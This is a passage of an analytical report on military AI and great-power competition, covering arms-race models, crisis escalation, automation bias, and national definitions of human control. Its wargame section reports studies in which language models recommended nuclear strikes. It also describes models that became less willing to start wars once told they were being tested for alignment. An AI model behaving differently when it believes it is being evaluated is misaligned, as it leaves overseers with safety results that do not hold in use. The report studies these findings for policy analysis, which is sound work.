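The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing about them, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This is consistent with the finding about early warning, which helps a state learn whether its rival has broken a restraint, while the race model is about who is ahead. Governments might therefore benefit from telling each other what they have deployed without revealing how well it works.

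The model fits a race for one decisive invention better than it fits military AI, in which forces buy many systems and replace them often. A badly tested targeting system also endangers the force that uses it, so commanders have a reason for caution that the model leaves out. Kempkey and colleagues consider pressure for hasty deployment plausible but "highly conditional". The pressure depends on how much performance or speed a force gives up for safety and how strongly it prefers predictable systems. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) also makes the severity of the safety trade-off a central variable in a model of two states, along with their relative knowledge and enmity.

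Experimental evidence is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but players' choices did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 per cent conditions. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

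In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind was less certain, because it was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first choice. Individuals in a short game are a poor stand-in for defence ministries, but the experiment suggests that seeing a rival take risks can lead others to take them too.

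### Have militaries reduced testing?

The United States provides the clearest evidence. Hegseth's memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and tells them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. In a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" and was "blowing up these barriers". He explicitly justified this by the need to win a race.

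The memo proves a change in policy, but not that anyone skipped a particular test. The staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office are not clear evidence of competitive pressure either, because Hegseth justified them as a way to reduce duplication and cost, not as a response to China. The strongest evidence for the race model would be a system that failed in use after officials had shortened its tests to keep up with a rival, but no such case is public.

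There is less evidence from the other four states. Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, but under the pressure of an actual war. Chinese specialists complain of weak testing, which may reflect inexperience more than haste. Britain now buys software faster but still requires continuing checks on AI models, and there is no public sign that Australia has relaxed its testing.

Some analysts doubt that cutting corners would help. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats AI competition as a marathon in which each country accumulates benefits, less the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages those risks well could overtake an early leader. This argument is persuasive for systems that a force will use for years, but less so for a cheap drone that may be obsolete in months.

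### States that want more than safety

The security dilemma assumes that states mainly want to keep what they have, but some states want more. Between the world wars, Britain and France thought Germany might only be insecure, so they adopted a fairly relaxed military posture. Jervis notes that this would have worked well if Germany had been content with the status quo. Hitler was not, and his army looked for ways to break through strong defences.

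This objection applies most strongly to Russia, which invaded Ukraine and has annexed parts of it. Fear of NATO may have contributed to the decision, but reassurance alone would not have protected Ukraine. China is harder to classify because Beijing wants control of Taiwan, which would be a major change, but describes its aim as preventing the permanent loss of its own territory. Beijing can want Taiwan and also fear for its missile submarines. If the AUKUS states limited their tracking of those submarines, they could ease that fear without making an invasion easier.

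If a rival wants more than its own security, strength may keep the peace better than restraint. Undersea vehicles that can lay mines, for example, would make it more dangerous for China to send an invasion fleet across the Taiwan Strait, but could not be used to occupy Chinese territory. The argument for deterrence is strongest for weapons that block an attack and weakest for those that could also destroy the rival's means of retaliation.

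### Whether AI favours defence

If AI favours defence, the dilemma should ease. A RAND Corporation study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, divides the question into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The study describes its assessment as preliminary and advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders.

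ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a scenario from the study in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones. The article mentions a mathematical model from the time of the First World War, and Lanchester's square law, which dates from then, shows how the cheap drones can win. The law measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so 475 drones would each have to be four times as effective to match 950. Greater numbers help whichever side has them, so this result does not settle whether attack or defence gains.

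The contest between hiding weapons and finding them matters more for the security dilemma. If AI made it easy to find submarines and mobile launchers, a first strike would become more attractive. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such a search even if a superintelligence conducted it. RAND's advice to invest in deception also implies that hiding will remain possible. Both points favour defence, but in 1914 the mere belief that offence had the advantage did harm.

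In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) rejects the theory behind this discussion. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it nearly always makes them compete, whichever weapons they have. Jervis could point to the naval agreements of the 1920s and the treaty limiting missile defences, but he admitted that such bans had been rare. If Rosato is right, choosing less threatening AI systems would do little to reduce competition between Washington and Beijing, though it could still make a first strike less tempting.

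### Advantages that do not last

The United States kept a long lead in stealth and precision weapons, but Scharre believes it will not do so in drones and AI because they spread too easily. Zhipu, for example, roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking within about five months. Rendall and colleagues note the argument that espionage could also make any lead short-lived. In a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants also questioned whether technological leadership automatically becomes military advantage.

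Rapid spread would change the games by shortening any lead. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a lead is so brief that deploying alone is worth 2.9 instead of 4. Mutual restraint, at 3, is then the best outcome, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A state would still have to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. If it could also catch up quickly after being left behind, so that holding back alone was worth 1.8, it would need to be only two-thirds sure.

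This reassurance depends on the state that is behind having time to catch up. A five-month lead matters little in a competition that lasts decades, but it could decide a war over Taiwan that ended within weeks.

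## Speed, error and escalation in a crisis

An arms race takes years, but leaders in a confrontation over Taiwan might have only hours or minutes to decide whether to fire. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first or escalate. It can fail even when both governments want to avoid war. Escalation is accidental if it results from an act nobody intended, such as a misfire. It is inadvertent if someone ordered the act but didn't expect the other side to see it as a serious escalation.

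AI could weaken crisis stability in four ways: less time to decide, deference to a machine's advice, unclear signals from uncrewed systems, and threats to nuclear forces. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail. The risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate older causes of failure, so these four effects matter most in combination.

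### Less time to decide

Automated systems can react to each other before anyone has understood the first move. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear of "flash wars". These are often compared to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. No authority can halt a fight between states the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

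Only some military systems work at this speed. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020), a Japanese think tank, counts cyber defence and missile defence among them, since waiting for a person to decide may mean losing. Decision-support software and loitering munitions usually leave time for human judgement. But a government that expects its rival's machines to act first may authorise its own in advance to act without human approval, even where a person would have time to decide.

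Faster software can also calm a crisis. If it sorts in ten minutes what took analysts three hours, commanders can spend the time saved thinking. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. Whether leaders gain time depends on how they use the speed. American forces in Iran used it to strike more targets, but they were already at war, not trying to prevent one.

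### How readily people follow a machine

People can die when operators trust a machine too much (automation bias) or reject output that deserves trust (algorithm aversion). In 2003, failures in the Patriot system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Its crews normally favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

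In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the three AUKUS states. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed human analyst or AI and could change their answer, which they did 23 per cent of the time. For AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

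Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier images, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Military training may therefore reduce automation bias without reducing algorithm aversion. But the public had taken the test three years earlier, the cadets were still students, and no lives were at stake.

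The participants could also check the aircraft's shape for themselves, whereas an officer reviewing a proposed target may see little beyond what the software displays. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was nearly always right. Improving a system's accuracy could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

### Signals from uncrewed systems

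A government that sends a crewed ship into danger shows that it is willing to risk lives. An uncrewed vessel sends a weaker signal, and a rival may think it can sink one without starting a war.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which people played China, the United States and its allies in a future East Asia full of autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, but China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, and the American players could not see the point of this.

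After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was the first loss. China also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then launched missiles at both fleets.

In a RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. The game only partly supports the common argument that uncrewed systems calm a crisis. A government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a drone rather than a crew, but this also makes an adversary more willing to shoot at the drone in the first place. In the western Pacific, crewed ships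 and submarines would often be close by, so people could still be in danger.

This was a single game, and its players had to imagine how future AI would behave. It shows how a misunderstanding could grow, but not how likely that is.

### What language models advise

The danger of following a machine's advice depends on what it recommends. To see what language models recommend, researchers have had them lead imaginary countries or asked them whether they would go to war.

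| Experiment | Models | How often they escalated | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented countries, 2024 | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | All five escalated at first; nuclear use was rare | None |
| Taiwan Strait game, 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | No single rate | 214 experts; similar on 9 to 16 of 21 actions |
| Invasion vignettes, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, plus four others in one scenario | GPT-4o-mini scored invasion above 50 out of 100 in 21% of answers | None |
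| Nuclear crisis games, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of games, depending on the model | None |
| Nuclear policy questions, 2026 | Eight American and Chinese models | Chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers | None |
| One-sided nuclear game, 2026 | Nine | Launched in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language | None |
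| War vignettes, 2026 | 20 | Average willingness of 21 out of 100, or 7 when told of a test | None |

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the first experiment, which Rivera and colleagues ran. The models chose peaceful actions more often than they escalated, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the only comparison of language models with human experts. In its wargame, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The experts played in 48 teams, while each language model simulated whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more likely than the experts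 to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the results.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o-mini 64,000 times to score its willingness to order a military intervention out of 100, varying seven facts across five scenarios. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23, while heavy civilian casualties lowered it by only 6. Of the five scenarios, the model was least willing to seize a self-governing island (30) and most willing to defend one (43), and both of these resemble a war over Taiwan. In a scenario resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine, average scores varied widely by model, from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

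Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

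Payne also included accidents, in which the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side responsible. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents, though the model had already chosen severe nuclear options. Gemini started the only deliberate all-out nuclear war.

Later studies found that small changes can alter models' answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put every question to the models five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek, which several Chinese military units have sought, gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 42 per cent of these prompts. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, far less often than they chose nuclear threats.

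*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) added one sentence telling 20 models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and all of them became less willing to start a war. A military that tells a model that its safety is being tested may therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold in use.

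None of these rates predicts what would happen in a real headquarters. Touchent made launching the winning move, Payne's games rewarded territorial gains, and the vignettes required a number. Real officers can ask for another satellite image, consult a lawyer or wait. A military would also give the model its own instructions and data. The instability is the most relevant finding for a headquarters, because staff who ask only once cannot tell whether the model would give the same advice again.

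### AI in nuclear warning and command

Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches. Nuclear command systems relay that warning to leaders and their orders to the forces. AI could help with both by sorting sensor data or recommending a response, without having any power to launch. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of an AI that had received false information.

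Even an accurate alarm is hard to interpret. Suppose software detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks. If the chance of an attack at each check is one in a million, an alarm is real only about 1 per cent of the time. If leaders in a crisis believe the chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm implies a 91 per cent chance of attack. Software cannot learn the right starting estimate from experience, because no state has suffered a nuclear missile attack.

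A second sensor is much more useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. With the same error rates, two alarms together would raise the peacetime figure from 1 to 99 per cent. AI could compare the sensors faster and expose false alarms. But if one model interprets both sensors, a single flaw could cause the same error in both, and the second alarm would add little.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every state would keep to this. They point to "dead hand", a Soviet system that set a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has reason to prepare a response that does not depend on them. Such a system might deter an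 attack, but it would make a false alarm more dangerous.

AI advice can still be a risk when a person is in charge of the launch. Software that gives leaders one recommendation and a countdown discourages critical thinking, though software that points out a conflict between two sensors supports it. The scholar James Johnson therefore generalizes too far when he argues that AI decision support will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

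### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

If AI made missile submarines and mobile launchers easy to find, a state that relies on them to retaliate might feel pressure to use them before losing them. But an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them at once, which is much harder than finding some of them. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each of four submarines at sea, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all four is 6 per cent. At 80 per cent per submarine it is 41 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 81 per cent. Against 100 mobile launchers, even a 95 per cent chance for each gives less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all. Launchers also keep moving after a satellite has photographed them, and at 40 kilometres an hour one can be 13 kilometres away 20 minutes later.

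These numbers favour the defender, but they hold only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A single breakthrough in detection or cyber attack on communications could affect many launchers at once. An attacker with good missile defences might also accept a few surviving launchers. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

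The AUKUS sonobuoy software is a hard case because crews could use it against both missile submarines and the attack submarines that threaten shipping. The physical limits of sonobuoys are reassuring. An aircraft has to drop them near a submarine, and they listen for hours over a limited area, so faster processing does not allow three navies to follow every Chinese missile submarine for weeks. China also has missiles on land, so its missile force does not depend on submarines alone.

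In a crisis, Beijing would see more patrol aircraft but not know how well their software worked. It might send more submarines to sea or disperse its mobile launchers to protect them. The AUKUS states could mistake either step for preparation to attack.

In a conventional war, an AUKUS aircraft crew could also sink a missile submarine that it had mistaken for an attack submarine. Better software might prevent this by telling the two apart, if commanders had ordered crews to leave missile submarines alone. The software's effect on crisis stability therefore depends heavily on where the aircraft patrol and on their crews' orders. There is no public evidence that the software makes a disarming strike on China possible.

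Countermeasures can create new dangers. RAND described Status-6, a planned Russian underwater drone that would carry a nuclear weapon, evade defences on its own and strike the American coast, presumably after an American first strike. It would help Russia retaliate, but its operators could have great difficulty recalling it once it was underwater.

### A hypothetical encounter in the Philippine Sea

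In this invented example, an Australian uncrewed vessel is listening for submarines east of Taiwan when a Chinese uncrewed vessel with a jammer and a gun approaches. Operators ashore supervise both by satellite. The vessels start six nautical miles apart and each heads towards the other at 15 knots, so they would meet after 12 minutes.

| Minute | Distance in nautical miles | What happens | What a person can do |
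|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Each vessel detects the other and alerts its operator | Either operator can order a turn |
| 3 | 4.5 | Chinese software recommends jamming, and the operator agrees | The Chinese operator can refuse or ask a superior |
| 4 | 4 | The Australian link fails, and a pre-set rule keeps the vessel on course for ten minutes | Nobody in Australia can steer it; officials can call Beijing but may not get an answer in time |
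| 8 | 2 | The Chinese vessel sends a radio warning, gets no reply and classifies the approaching vessel as a threat | The Chinese operator can stop jamming, turn away or forbid firing |
| 10 | 1 | The Chinese gun disables the Australian vessel | The operator can stop this only if the gun needs approval or allows a veto |
| 11 | About 1 | Australian headquarters still sees only a lost link | Staff can investigate, but cannot yet tell jamming from a fault or an attack |
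| 40 | Not applicable | A crewed P-8A arrives, and a Chinese frigate tracks it with radar | Both crews can talk, wait or leave |

The Australian operator has four minutes to act. The Chinese operator has up to ten, but may misread the situation because the jamming has made the other vessel seem to ignore a warning. Automation bias would make this worse if the operator accepted the threat label without asking why the vessel had gone silent.

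From minute 10, the lack of a crew helps Canberra because nobody has died and it can wait for evidence without abandoning anyone at sea. That advantage shrinks at minute 40, when a mistake could kill the people aboard the P-8A or the frigate.

Australia's most important decision came before the voyage, when someone wrote the rule for what the vessel would do if it lost contact. A rule to turn away would probably have ended the encounter by minute 5, but it would also have let China use a jammer to drive off any uncrewed Australian vessel.

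## What each government means by human control

In the Philippine Sea example, a pre-set rule kept the Australian vessel on course after its link failed, and nobody could steer it. Australia could argue that the vessel was under human control because people had written and approved the rule. Others would answer that human control ended when the link failed.

China, Russia and the AUKUS states all endorse some human role in the use of autonomous weapons. They are parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members affirmed guiding principles on these weapons. According to a paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022), one principle is that human responsibility "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody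 can stop.

### The United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense sets its rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive bans no weapon. It also does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the 2012 version, and it is not in the 2023 version either.

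The directive relies on a review process instead. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and that trained operators can switch it off. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the process in urgent cases.

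A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, does not need this review. Under the directive, an operator can select a target by picking out a particular column of tanks, but not by telling a drone to attack any tank of a certain model.

The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines or systems that are not weapons. It also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Pentagon officials refused to say which weapons had gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot use past decisions to learn what "appropriate" means.

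### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A force could arguably meet that definition by grounding its drones after their first mistaken attack.

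In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He also doubted that officials had analysed the risks sufficiently on a "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A Pentagon official, responding to similar concerns in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", although the directive requires less than that.

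The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill, still a draft in October, would define the American standard more precisely. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the bill's requirements, including human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of how the system selected its targets. The bill would also write the review process into law and forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

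### China's five conditions

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control during the entire mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
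- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* interprets these five conditions as cumulative, so that a weapon lacking any one of them is allowed with "appropriate" human involvement. A glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy supports this reading by describing the five as characteristics that an unacceptable system "should meet", though the list is not exhaustive.

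Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five conditions, since it could attack their own troops. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add little. When China proposed almost the same list in 2018, Lawfare warned that such a ban could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising less extreme weapons.

In interviews quoted in *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Chinese delegates denied that their definition was narrow. They said technology could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may be right about the technology, but a weapon with no human oversight would still fall outside the ban if it did not learn during its mission.

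China's description of acceptable weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. This leaves a gap for weapons that nobody can suspend but that do not meet all five conditions. Many drones operating under heavy jamming could fall into this gap. China (2025) has since repeated more general principles, such as "people centered" AI and compliance with international humanitarian law.

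### Russia, Britain and Australia

Russia believes existing international law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. It made this case in a 2022 working paper, collected in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to choose how. The methods it suggests include making equipment more reliable, limiting a weapon's targets and its time and area of operation, and being able to switch it off.

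Russia has also defined lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without an operator's involvement. The V2U, the drone that has probably chosen its own targets in Ukraine, destroys itself when it attacks. Russia could therefore class it as ordnance and argue that it is not an autonomous weapon, although it is not known to have done so publicly.

Britain set out its policy in a 2022 Ministry of Defence paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system before it operates, so a British commander does not have to watch every attack.

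For Australia, human control covers a weapon's whole life. In a 2019 paper for the CCW talks, it described a "system of control" that runs from legal review, design and testing to training, rules of engagement and evaluation after use. This approach covers decisions made years before a battle, which can matter as much as those made during it. Its weakness is that a military can meet the requirements at every stage and still have nobody able to stop a particular attack. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, offers draft procedures for units using AI in targeting because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

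### Three test cases

The table applies each position to three situations, assuming the attack is otherwise lawful. The American entries on the drone and on missile defence follow from the directive's wording. All the other entries are inferences, because no government has published a ruling on these cases.

| Government | A drone loses its link and hits the target its pilot chose | An operator approves a machine-proposed target every few seconds | A supervised system fires at incoming missiles |
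|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permitted without senior review | Permitted; no minimum time | Permitted without senior review |
| China | Not "unacceptable", but nobody can suspend it | Not "unacceptable" | Permitted if the crew can stop it |
| Russia | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Britain | Permitted if earlier limits suit the context | Doubtful if the operator cannot judge the target | Permitted |
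| Australia | Permitted if testing and orders covered lost links | Depends on training and targeting rules | Permitted |

If the original target has gone and the drone picks another, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon under the American directive, and a design meant to do this would need senior review. With different software settings, the same drone could attack only its original target or choose a new one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. If a drone of this kind were jammed, only a rule in its software or in its operator's orders would stop it from choosing its own target.

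The largest gap in the definitions appears when operators approve targets rapidly. An operator who spends five seconds on each target can approve 720 in an hour. If 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong, about 14 of those approvals are mistakes, and automation bias makes them harder to catch. Critics raised this problem at a Washington hearing in September, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

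The wartime figure from Iran of a thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Several teams could have shared the work, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. The American directive would not have required anyone to take longer, because it does not apply to decision-support systems that are not weapons. The main limit is therefore the law of war, which requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. Britain's wording offers the best basis for objecting to rapid approval, because an operator who only presses a button is hardly "involved" in a way that suits the context.

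Missile defence is the easiest case for autonomy because a person may react too slowly to help. The American exemption from senior review applies to supervised systems that protect bases, vessels and vehicles from attacks that leave little time to respond. It covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. This distinction depends on the system identifying its target correctly, but the Patriot accidents of 2003 involved aircraft with people aboard.

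### A matter of degree or a clear line

In an October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn argued that people should ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, instead of asking "Is it autonomous?" That discretion depends on how people use the weapon as well as on its technology. A missile that searches a small patch of empty sea for one type of warship and a drone that searches a city for anyone who looks like a soldier may both count as autonomous, but the missile has little discretion and the drone has far more.

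Horowitz and Kahn also want lawmakers to distinguish between deciding to start an operation, choosing targets, and using a weapon against them. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a planning tool that gives commanders bad advice. They fear that confusion over these differences is already producing bad policy, and cite the dozens of pages of detailed rules in the Senate's draft bill.

Supporters of a prohibition reply that treating human control as a matter of degree lets each military decide for itself how much autonomy is too much. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate levels" ambiguous in both versions of its directive, and for allowing development to continue under existing law and its own procedures. Bode et al. (2023) argue that without new legal norms, what militaries do with these weapons will set the standard for human control. The V2U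 lends weight to this concern, because other forces may come to treat such drones as normal if Russia keeps using them and nobody objects effectively.

The law could limit autonomy even though, as Horowitz and Kahn rightly say, it varies by degree. Speed also varies by degree, and governments still set speed limits. But there is no agreed way to measure a weapon's discretion, so a prohibition could depend on something easier to define. The ICRC, for example, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to regulate the rest. The ban on targeting people would be fairly clear, though there would still be some argument over how predictable a weapon's effects must be.

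### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Definitions also mattered in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the American military was already using. Hegseth's January order required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *US AI arms race* (2026), Anthropic had begun with 25 pages of restrictions and reduced them to two conditions. The military was not to use Anthropic's products for domestic surveillance of Americans, or in fully autonomous weapons operating without human control.

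Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle and accepted that they might one day be necessary for defence. He also argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

The Pentagon believed that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses a tool. It also had a practical concern, stated in Trump's June memorandum, that a company could disable or degrade an AI system troops depend on. This concern is reasonable for a system in use during a battle, but less convincing as an objection to limits that both sides agree on before signing a contract.

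When Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" in February and March. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The war on Iran began during this dispute, while Maven was reportedly still using Claude.

The June memorandum applied the Pentagon's position more widely. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with it, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit government use. The wording is narrower, since one request for a limit is not a repeated pattern, but few suppliers would want to risk a contract on that distinction.

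In mid-July the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it said they did not have to do so immediately. That appears to be the latest public instruction, and it could change with the outcome of the litigation. Meanwhile the National Security Agency kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence and attack. One recently departed official compared stopping that work completely to "unilateral disarmament".

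### Whether a supplier can restrain a military

A supplier has the most influence when its product is hard to replace and runs on the supplier's own computers. The Air Force's retreat and the continued tests of Mythos suggest that Anthropic had some influence of this kind. The company would have much less influence over a model on a closed military network, where it might not be able to see how people used the model.

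Competition among suppliers further weakens each one's ability to set terms. Project Maven continued after Google left in 2018, and GenAI.mil already offers models from several companies. A refusal can still delay a programme, raise its cost and make a private disagreement public. Anthropic's refusal may have more effect through legislation than through its contract, because the Senate's proposed rules are partly a response to unease about the administration's AI policies.

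Anthropic's conditions were also narrow. Horowitz and Kahn point out that it is not yet clear what large language models would add to autonomous weapons, which generally need small, specialised programs. The conditions would not have prevented Claude from helping to propose targets for people to approve. A company that wanted to limit that use would need terms on decision support, such as a minimum review time or a requirement to check how old the data is.

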